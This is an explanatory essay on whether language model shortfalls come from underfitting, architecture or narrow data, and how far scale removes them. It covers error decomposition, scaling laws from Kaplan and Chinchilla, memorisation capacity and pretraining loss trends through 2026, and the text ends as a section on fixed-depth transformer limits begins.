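# Do underfitting, model design or narrow training data limit what AI can learn, and do scale and varied data remove the limits?

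## What the claim says and the different ways a model can fall short

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. For much of the time since 2020, developers improved them mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some think the models face fixed limits, because a model may be too small for its data, its design may rule out certain computations whatever it learns, or its training data may cover too little of what people later ask of it. Others think most of these apparent limits come from small models and narrow data, and recede as models grow and their data broadens.

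The answer matters to anyone forecasting AI capability, because extending a past trend assumes that nothing in the method will stop it. If a shortfall comes from model size or data, more spending will reduce it, and the forecaster has to estimate by how much and how soon. If it comes from the design, more spending won't improve performance on that task until someone changes the design. Fortune (2025) reported that company leaders' forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system as capable as people across most intellectual work) were helping to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in computing hardware and energy.

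### How a language model learns and predicts

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Training compares the model's predictions with real text. The usual measure is the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero, while one that gave equal probability to each of 256 possible characters would have a loss of log₂ 256 = 8 bits per character. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, would change the loss, then adjusts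 every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over a very large amount of text.

The objective doesn't specify how the model should lower the loss. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that good prediction requires keeping all the predictively useful information in the data, so the model can't cheat the objective itself, but it can still memorise and pick up surface correlations.

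*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the writer Gwern Branwen published on 28 May 2020, describes the order in which a model learns things. Learning letter frequencies alone lowers the loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Vocabulary and punctuation lower it to 3 or 4, and associations between words to a little under 3. Around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People who predict the text themselves reach roughly 0.7. The late gains are tiny. In a sentence about a woman called Janelle, for example, always getting the pronoun right instead of guessing "he" or "she" at random lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen infers that the last small reductions in loss demand the most reasoning and knowledge of the world. It also follows that a model can have a nearly ideal average loss and still lack a whole ability.

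Most current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position gathers information from the positions before it. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It scores how well each position's query matches the keys at earlier positions, then adds to that position's vector an average of the values, weighted towards the best matches. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. The number of layers stays the same however hard the question is, which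 limits how many successive steps the model can use to produce each token.

### Where the error comes from

Suppose a model predicts worse than it might. Learning theory divides the gap into three parts, using four different losses, all measured on fresh text from the same source as the training data:

- B, the loss of the best possible predictor of any kind, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable
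- A, the lowest loss that any setting of this architecture's weights can reach
- D, the loss of the weights that fit the training examples best
- T, the loss of the weights that training actually ends with

Then T − B = (A − B) + (D − A) + (T − D), where A − B is the approximation error, D − A the estimation error and T − D the optimisation error. If U is the loss on the inputs people give the model in use, U − T is a further gap, which comes from poor coverage. The usual split leaves this gap out because it applies only when the inputs in training and in use come from the same source.

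| Part | What has gone wrong | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | No setting of the weights gives the right answers | More weights if the model is too small; a different design if the limit is structural |
| Estimation | The examples leave several functions in play, and the model has the wrong one | More examples from the same source, or a design that favours the right kind of function |
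| Optimisation | Good weights exist and fit the data, but training ends elsewhere | Longer training, a better algorithm, or examples that show intermediate steps |
| Coverage | People use the model in situations that the training source lacks | Data from those situations, or more varied data generally |

Underfitting means that a model predicts its training data less well than is possible. Approximation error and optimisation error can both cause it. Overfitting means that a model does well on its training examples but noticeably worse on new ones from the same source, which is the usual sign of estimation error. A high training loss alone does not show whether no suitable weights exist or training failed to find them. To tell these apart, a researcher needs either a proof that no weights would work or a set of working weights built by hand.

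The split is less tidy in practice. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data equally well, so D depends on which one training reaches, and the training method's inductive bias (its tendency toward some solutions over others) determines that. Stopping training early sometimes gives better predictions on new text than the best fit to the training data would, which makes T − D negative. In textbook theory, a bigger model also has lower approximation error but higher estimation error. Large neural networks often don't show this tradeoff, and Branwen lists the reason among the field's heavily debated questions.

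### Exclusive-or, worked in full

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single-layer perceptron, one of the earliest neural networks, cannot compute it. The perceptron multiplies its inputs x₁ and x₂ by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. To get all four cases right, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

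| x₁, x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | b ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding those for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. No values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy both, so a perceptron can get at most three of the four cases right. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5, for instance, it misses only (1, 1). This is entirely approximation error, and the limit is structural. More examples would repeat the same four cases, and longer training would only move the weights between settings that each get at least one case wrong.

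Adding one hidden layer removes this limit. Let one hidden unit, h₁, output 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, meaning at least one input is 1, and let another, h₂, output 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, meaning both inputs are 1. The final unit outputs 1 when h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0. This total is −0.5 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0.5 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the output is correct in all four cases.

The repaired network can still fail for other reasons. Ordinary "or" fits the training examples as well as exclusive-or does if they include every case except (1, 1). If the source does produce (1, 1) but the sample missed it by chance, the problem is estimation, and a larger sample fixes it. The problem is coverage if the source never produces (1, 1), and more samples from that source won't help. Even with all four cases present, gradient descent can start from bad weights and stall before it reaches a solution.

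A model can sometimes learn a case missing from its training data. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on rows of binary cells in which each cell's next value was the exclusive-or of itself and its two neighbours. Gray withheld the correct output for one of the eight possible input patterns throughout training. Methods that predict from similar examples must fail on this pattern, and scored 0%, because changing any one bit reverses the answer, so its closest neighbours all have the opposite output. But the transformers had to predict several steps in a row, so a wrong guess for the withheld pattern caused errors in later cells whose values did count in training. Some transformers recovered the missing rule entry, a few of them perfectly.

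Gray's experiment illustrates the different kinds of error in one system. An exact solver found that one step of the rollout left the hidden outputs undetermined, while two steps determined them completely, so the data contained enough information. Suitable weights also existed, but training often failed to find them. After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded. When Gray trained for 220 passes on patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can never do more than interpolate between similar examples, but it leaves open how often large language models go beyond such interpolation in ordinary training.

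### Why universal approximation does not settle the dispute

A network with one hidden layer can compute exclusive-or, which suggests that a big enough network might be able to compute anything. Universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians began proving for neural networks in the late 1980s, make a version of this idea precise. If the hidden units meet mild conditions, then for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance ε greater than zero, some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of the function everywhere on that set.

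The theorem guarantees that some network exists, but sets no practical bound on its number of hidden units. For functions of n bits, a simple construction uses one hidden unit for each input whose answer is 1, which amounts to storing a lookup table. The table has four rows for two bits and 2³⁰⁰ rows for 300 bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a network would also need a separate training example for nearly every row, because what it stored about one input would not help it with any other.

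The existence of good weights also doesn't imply that gradient descent will reach them, or that a feasible amount of data will single them out. The guarantee covers only the chosen set of inputs, whereas a text can always get longer. It also allows a different network for each function and tolerance, while a transformer in use has the same number of layers for everything. Theorists have worked out the consequences of this constraint in detail. Branwen, though an advocate of scale, is similarly suspicious of universality results because many algorithms solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe.

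### The case for scale

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge helped at first and then held progress back. The essay is about search and learning in general, so a reader can accept it and still think that the transformer, or next-token training, is the wrong general method.

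Branwen makes a bolder claim, which he calls the strong scaling hypothesis. The hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training larger networks will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The essay appeared in the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

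The argument rests on the observation that "neural nets are lazy". Networks learn memorised fragments and superficial cues most quickly, so a small model, or one with narrow data, ends training with a shortcut that scores well enough. Arithmetic shows why scale might change this. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, so memorising is the simpler solution on a small dataset. But no network can store every sum that appears, openly or implicitly, in text from across the internet. With enough examples, addition itself becomes the simplest solution that still predicts the data. Branwen cites video-game experiments that fit the pattern. Agents trained on hundreds of levels got worse at other levels, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

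The argument requires both a large model and varied data. Training would not push a huge model on narrow data, or a tiny model on varied data, towards a general solution.

Branwen also lists ways it could have gone wrong, which closely match the kinds of error above. Learning to reason might have required more text than exists, a model far too large to build, or a different architecture. Or training might have kept absorbing facts without learning anything deeper. Branwen concluded from GPT-3 that none of these had happened so far, but that doesn't show that none will. *larger language models may disappoint you* identifies the step that remains uncertain. The loss might keep falling until only true randomness is left in the text, or it might level off earlier, when the remaining patterns are "too hard" for the models.

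### The case for limits

The sceptics agree that scale alone will not be enough, but for different reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since around 2000 that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond the range of their training examples and need explicit symbolic rules alongside learning. In 2019 François Chollet, creator of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of small visual puzzles, distinguished local generalisation (success close to familiar examples) from broader kinds. Gray targets that distinction and presents the exclusive-or experiment as a case of a transformer moving from local to broader generalisation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that making language models larger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Fortune.

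Ilya Sutskever's view carries particular weight because he is a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI and was an early believer in scale. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. He also pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours.

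This complaint is about how much data learning takes and how well the results generalize, not about whether neural networks can represent the right solutions. In the same conversation, Sutskever said there was "nothing deep learning can't do". He later clarified, according to The Decoder (2025), that scaling would keep bringing improvements but "something important" would still be missing. By July 2026, his company, Safe Superintelligence, had secured a large supply of Nvidia computing power. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the deal, quotes him as saying that the company now has research worth scaling up, so his disagreement with the scale camp is about what to scale.

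Edwards's *A Bitter Lesson* reports that Sepp Hochreiter, co-inventor of an older architecture, the LSTM, objects to the transformer mainly because the computation it needs rises with the square of the text's length. He expects other architectures to benefit from scale too, if developers try scaling them.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey's best-known result, that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Some 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment, so people at the companies that train the largest models were a minority of respondents.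 Because respondents could skip topics, the 76% may describe fewer than 475 people. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems.

In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents said human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, which suggests that many thought these were missing from current approaches. The 24 researchers on the report's panel also pointed to weak long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past episodes, as summarised in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A respondent could doubt that scaling would fill these gaps and still expect larger models to keep improving at unfamiliar problems, because the survey question on scaling was only about whether current approaches, scaled up, would reach AGI.

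## Underfitting: how model size, data and compute set the prediction error

In February 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that all four sizes of their language model GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, still underfit the training text, about 40 gigabytes of web pages. The loss on those pages was close to the loss on pages kept out of training, whereas a model that was mostly memorising would have done much better on the pages it had seen. Both losses fell as the models grew, and longer training was still lowering the loss too.

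In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss followed a power law in the number of weights, over models from under a thousand weights to 1.5 billion. When neither data nor training time was limiting the model, each doubling of the weights lowered the loss by about 5%. They also concluded that most of any increase in computation should go towards larger models. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed the advice, and the largest models of 2020 to 2022, with 175 to 530 billion weights, were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

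Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that models built on the advice of Kaplan and colleagues had been trained on far too little data. The two groups disagreed partly because of the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, which developers lower gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A model in the middle of a long schedule has not yet had the small late adjustments that lower its loss, so short runs looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length. This distortion was largest at small compute budgets, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it really does. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues tested also had fewer than 100 million weights, far fewer than the models their advice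 was for.

### What each term of the formula measures

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants estimated from the runs. The loss is an average per token and uses natural logarithms.

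E, the irreducible loss, is what remains when N and D both grow without bound. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even an ideal predictor would face. The fit alone can't establish this. If transformers of every size predicted some kind of text poorly, and more data never helped, E would include that extra loss as well as the entropy.

A/N^α, the size term, is the approximation error of a transformer with N weights.

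The data term, B/D^β, combines estimation error and optimisation error. Its derivation assumes that the model sees each token once, so a smaller D means both fewer examples and fewer steps of gradient descent. One-pass training also removes the usual sign of overfitting, a gap between training and test loss, because every token is new to the model and the training loss therefore estimates the loss on fresh text. In this setting, a loss above E mostly means that the model is too small or has trained too briefly, which is underfitting.

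The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these exponents, doubling the weights shrinks the size term by about 21%, and doubling the tokens shrinks the data term by about 18%. Halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many weights, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

To test the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model from their laboratory, DeepMind. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or 5 × 10²³ for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The table gives each model's predicted loss under the 2022 constants and under a later set.

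| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| **2022 constants:** irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| **2024 re-fit:** irreducible loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

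Under the 2022 constants, the data term accounts for 83% of the loss that Gopher could in principle have avoided, and the size term accounts for the other 17%. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher but trained on more data, which raised the size term by 0.03 and lowered the data term by 0.09.

Results from the trained models supported this. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Chinchilla also used a slightly better version of the training algorithm, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a smaller, better-controlled test, training two models with 10²¹ operations each. The model with 2.8 billion weights, close to the size they recommended, beat the one with 4.74 billion, close to the size the 2020 advice implied.

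The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper by reading each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. The published formula fitted these points poorly, partly because rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. Refitting the formula to the recovered points gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

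The correction supports the paper's main advice, as a short calculation shows. Making a model 1% larger and training it on 1% fewer tokens keeps compute the same, but lowers the size term by α per cent and raises the data term by β per cent. The best split of compute is therefore where α × (size term) equals β × (data term). With the 2022 constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which would mean it still needed far more data. Those constants imply about 70 tokens per weight, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their two other methods. With the re-fitted constants, both products are about 0.028, so Chinchilla was almost exactly at the optimum. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the method under a range of disturbances and also supported the advice.

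Gopher was short of data under both the 2022 constants and the re-fit two years later, but whether size alone could have made up for it depends on which constants are used. With the 2022 constants, a model of unlimited size trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. With the corrected constants, it would reach 1.95 and beat Chinchilla's 1.97.

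The figure of 20 tokens per weight minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out. A compute-optimal model is still underfit, because more training would lower its loss further, although a larger model trained for the same total cost would reach a lower loss still. Many developers now train small models far past 20 tokens per weight, since a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. So how underfit a model is left is largely a decision about cost, at least while fresh text is available.

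It is less certain how far the curve extends. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the curve of best achievable loss bent slightly as compute budgets grew, so projections from very small models differed from projections from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original data well when fitted to all of it, but predicts larger held-out runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. E is the most extreme extrapolation, because it describes a model and a dataset of infinite size, and is not a measured limit on language models. Its estimate rose from 1.69 to 1.82 when the formula was fitted better to much the same runs.

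### Why bigger models don't simply memorise

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues described how large models can avoid the textbook tradeoff between approximation and estimation error. In this pattern, called double descent, a model's error on new examples falls as the model grows, rises near the size at which it can only just fit every training example, then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues showed double descent in modern deep networks the same year. At the peak, the model has essentially one way to fit all the examples, including the mislabelled ones, and that fit tends to be contorted. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and gradient descent tends to end at a smoother one. Double descent is strongest when the data is noisy and the model is trained on it many times. Large language models that are trained on most of their text only once are far from the peak, which is one reason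 their losses follow such regular curves.

Storage capacity limits what a model can learn, and researchers have measured it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies so that they knew exactly how much information the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight using random strings of bits, which leave a model nothing to learn except the strings themselves. The higher figure is consistent with the simpler task, because a model that answers questions about a person has to do more than reproduce a string.

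By these figures, a large model could store only a small part of its training text word for word. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, so at 3.6 bits each it could store about 250 billion bits. At a loss of 1.94, or 2.8 bits per token, its 1.4 trillion tokens of training text still contain about 3.9 trillion bits that the model fails to predict. Even if Chinchilla used every weight for memorising, it could store only about 6% of those bits. It therefore has to lower its loss mainly by finding regularities that apply to many texts, and Branwen's argument for scale relies on this pressure towards general solutions. When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of real text, the models memorised until they were full, and then stored less about each individual text while predicting new text better.

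When a model fails to learn a fact that appears only a handful of times in its training data, the cause is often a lack of repeated exposure, even if the model has enough capacity. Making the model larger doesn't add exposures, and more data helps only if it contains the fact.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved an upper bound on the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on new text. The bound depends on the number of weights per training token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its weights are stored with only a few bits each. It rests on the idea that a model with a short description can't have memorized many chance details of its training data. The bound tightens as models grow along the compute-optimal path, even though the ratio of weights to tokens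 stays at about one weight per 20 tokens. This is because larger models have less variable losses and lose less accuracy when their weights are stored with fewer bits, as the information they take in grows more slowly than their number of weights.

This result applies to new text from the same source as the training text. It gives no guarantee about situations missing from that source, and a model with a tiny gap between training and test loss can still have a high loss. For models on the compute-optimal path, the result does rule out the possibility that memorising explains more and more of the fall in loss at large scale.

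### Losses since 2022

The leading companies kept their losses mostly secret for several years, until OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Base models have been pretrained on text but not trained further. The scores use natural logarithms.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 37% on average (geometric mean), and 0.91 means 40%. The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94 because OpenAI tested on program code, which is much more predictable than prose.

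Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the series for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The 13 models were all tested on the same held-out code. A two-part linear fit to the scores changes slope in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast, even with OpenAI's newest internal model excluded.

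Progress along the slower line was uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, a drop that would take more than three years at the line's rate of 0.022 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but differs little from it in loss. Anyone looking at this series at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had hit a limit.

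A standard scaling law would also have predicted further slowing. If a developer splits training computation C optimally between model size and data, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). The 2024 re-fit gives γ of about 0.18, so ten times the computation removes about a third of the loss above E. Suppose that loss is 0.30. Successive tenfold increases in computation reduce it to 0.20, 0.13 and 0.09. The gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.07 to less than 0.05, while each increase takes ten times as much computation as the last.

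The same relation implies that the loss falls at a rate of γ × g × (L − E), where g is the growth rate of the logarithm of computation. L − E was smaller by 2026 than in 2022, so for the loss to fall seven times as fast, either γ × g must have increased more than sevenfold or the constants of the law must have changed because OpenAI had changed how it trained its models.

Several explanations fit the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous commenter's reply to METR, argues that it mostly reflects a backlog in scaling up pretraining. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing hardware than its earlier base models had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. If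 gw is right, the steep fall reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should ease once the backlog is gone.

Better algorithms could also steepen the curve, particularly if their benefit grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help little or not at all in small training runs and much more in large ones. His example, with invented numbers, is the mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in one 100,000 times larger. A company that had put off large runs would get several such gains at once when it resumed them.

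Evidence from Anthropic, another leading developer, suggests that OpenAI's delays do not fully describe recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, released the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve ends with three unreleased models, and the one from November 2026 has a sharply lower loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The same article quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of the 2020 paper, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and often much less. That is under 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla four years earlier. Much of the progress since then must have come from better data and methods, which change the constants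 in a scaling law, so no single law can forecast their effects.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. The plot against time shows that the flat stretch before 2026 was not a lower limit, but it can't show whether OpenAI moved faster along an old curve or moved to a better one.

### How far the OpenAI series can be trusted

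The held-out code comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and Mowshowitz reports that the company acknowledges there isn't much of it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. A small test set is less of a problem here than in a comparison of different tests, since all the models predicted the same text. Testing on code is a more serious problem because developers now put more code into training, so a recent model could improve on this test without improving much at anything else.

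Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also make losses per token hard to compare. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one of about 200,000. With a larger vocabulary, a text usually needs fewer tokens, and each carries more information. If a new tokenizer cuts the number of tokens by 10%, a model that predicts the whole text as well as before will have a loss per token about 11% higher. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If it did not, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, which could explain some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. It would not explain a break in February 2026, nearly two years after GPT-4o changed the tokenizer.

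The floor for this text, meaning the lowest loss any model could reach, is also unknown. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki listed this among the difficulties with his proposal that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. If the floor is 0.6, the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the avoidable loss, and pretraining has begun to run out of room for improvement. If the floor is 0.2, the same drop removes only a fifth, and most of the improvement is still to come. Pachocki forecasts further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but the loss curve itself doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a given loss.

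Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* answers some of these objections using open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights, and measured the loss of the base model each was built on, adjusting for differences in tokenizer. He used nine datasets of web text, code and other material, all too new to have been in the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his results hardly changed with the kind he used. Loss on code is therefore less likely to be a misleading guide to loss in general. The question remains open for OpenAI's models, because their training data may lean towards code in ways that the open models' data does not.

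### Capability at a fixed loss

Ivanov mainly wanted to know whether models with the same loss have the same abilities. He used each model's loss and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Overall, the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would have happened without any improvement in next-token prediction.

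OpenAI's models show the same thing more clearly. The losses and index scores below are from Anthropic's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, but its capability falls between theirs. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In that stage, models such as o1 and o3 learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Pretraining loss does not capture the effect of this reasoning, because it measures the base model's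 immediate guess at the next token. Pachocki notes in the post that a chain of thought does not lower this loss.

Pretraining loss and a system's capability are therefore related but distinct. For nearly three years, the series made it look as if pretraining had stopped improving after GPT-4, but the systems built on it kept getting better.

Loss can also fall while an ability stays the same. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested OPT and Pythia, two families of older open models. On 250 four-option mathematics questions from MMLU, the OPT models scored 19% to 20% at every size from 125 million to 30 billion weights, below the 25% expected from guessing. Over the same range, their loss fell by 31%, from 3.1 to about 2.1, and accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín suggests that the models were learning to give wrong answers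 confidently, and that increasing size beyond one or two billion weights helped little on tasks like the MMLU questions.

The models may simply have been learning the answer format, which could lower their loss a great deal before they could do any of the mathematics. If the loss is for the correct answer, as Marín's formula implies, a fall from 3.1 to 2.1 means the typical probability of the correct answer rose from about 4.5% to 12%. A model that ignored the question and gave each of the four options 25% would have a loss of 1.39, so even the largest models had not fully learned that the answer must be one of four options.

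Guessing could also explain the scores below chance. On 250 questions, guessing has a standard error of 2.7 points, so 20% is less than two standard errors below the expected 25%. Every model answered the same questions, so if most of them favoured the same letter, most would have scored about the same. Marín also swapped attention patterns between two OPT models, and in that experiment reports MMLU scores of 50% and 44% for the unmodified models, far from the flat 20% elsewhere. All the MMLU scores reported for that experiment are consistent with a test of only 16 questions.

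Marín calls these questions knowledge-intensive, but college mathematics and abstract algebra mostly require reasoning, so the study reveals little about how many facts a model can store. It also doesn't identify a limit of the architecture, and Marín, who ran the experiments in January 2024, leaves the cause open. Chinchilla, a transformer trained on the same next-token objective with much more data, scored 67.5% across all of MMLU. That average includes many easier subjects, so it doesn't prove that scale alone would have raised the mathematics scores. OpenAI's later results in mathematics came from models that had reinforcement learning and written reasoning as well as a lower loss. For these two model families, the experiment does establish that average loss can fall smoothly over a 240-fold range of sizes while a particular skill doesn't improve.

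## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Measurements like Marín's can show that a skill has stopped improving, but only a proof can show that no setting of the weights would produce that skill. Theorists have found several such proofs for transformers, all of which assume a fixed number of layers.

A transformer computes all positions in a layer at the same time, so a longer text needs more arithmetic but no more layers. The computation at position 5,000 uses results from the layer below and does not depend on the result for position 4,999 in the same layer. A transformer with 100 layers therefore answers a 100,000-token question in the same 100 rounds of computation as a 10-token question.

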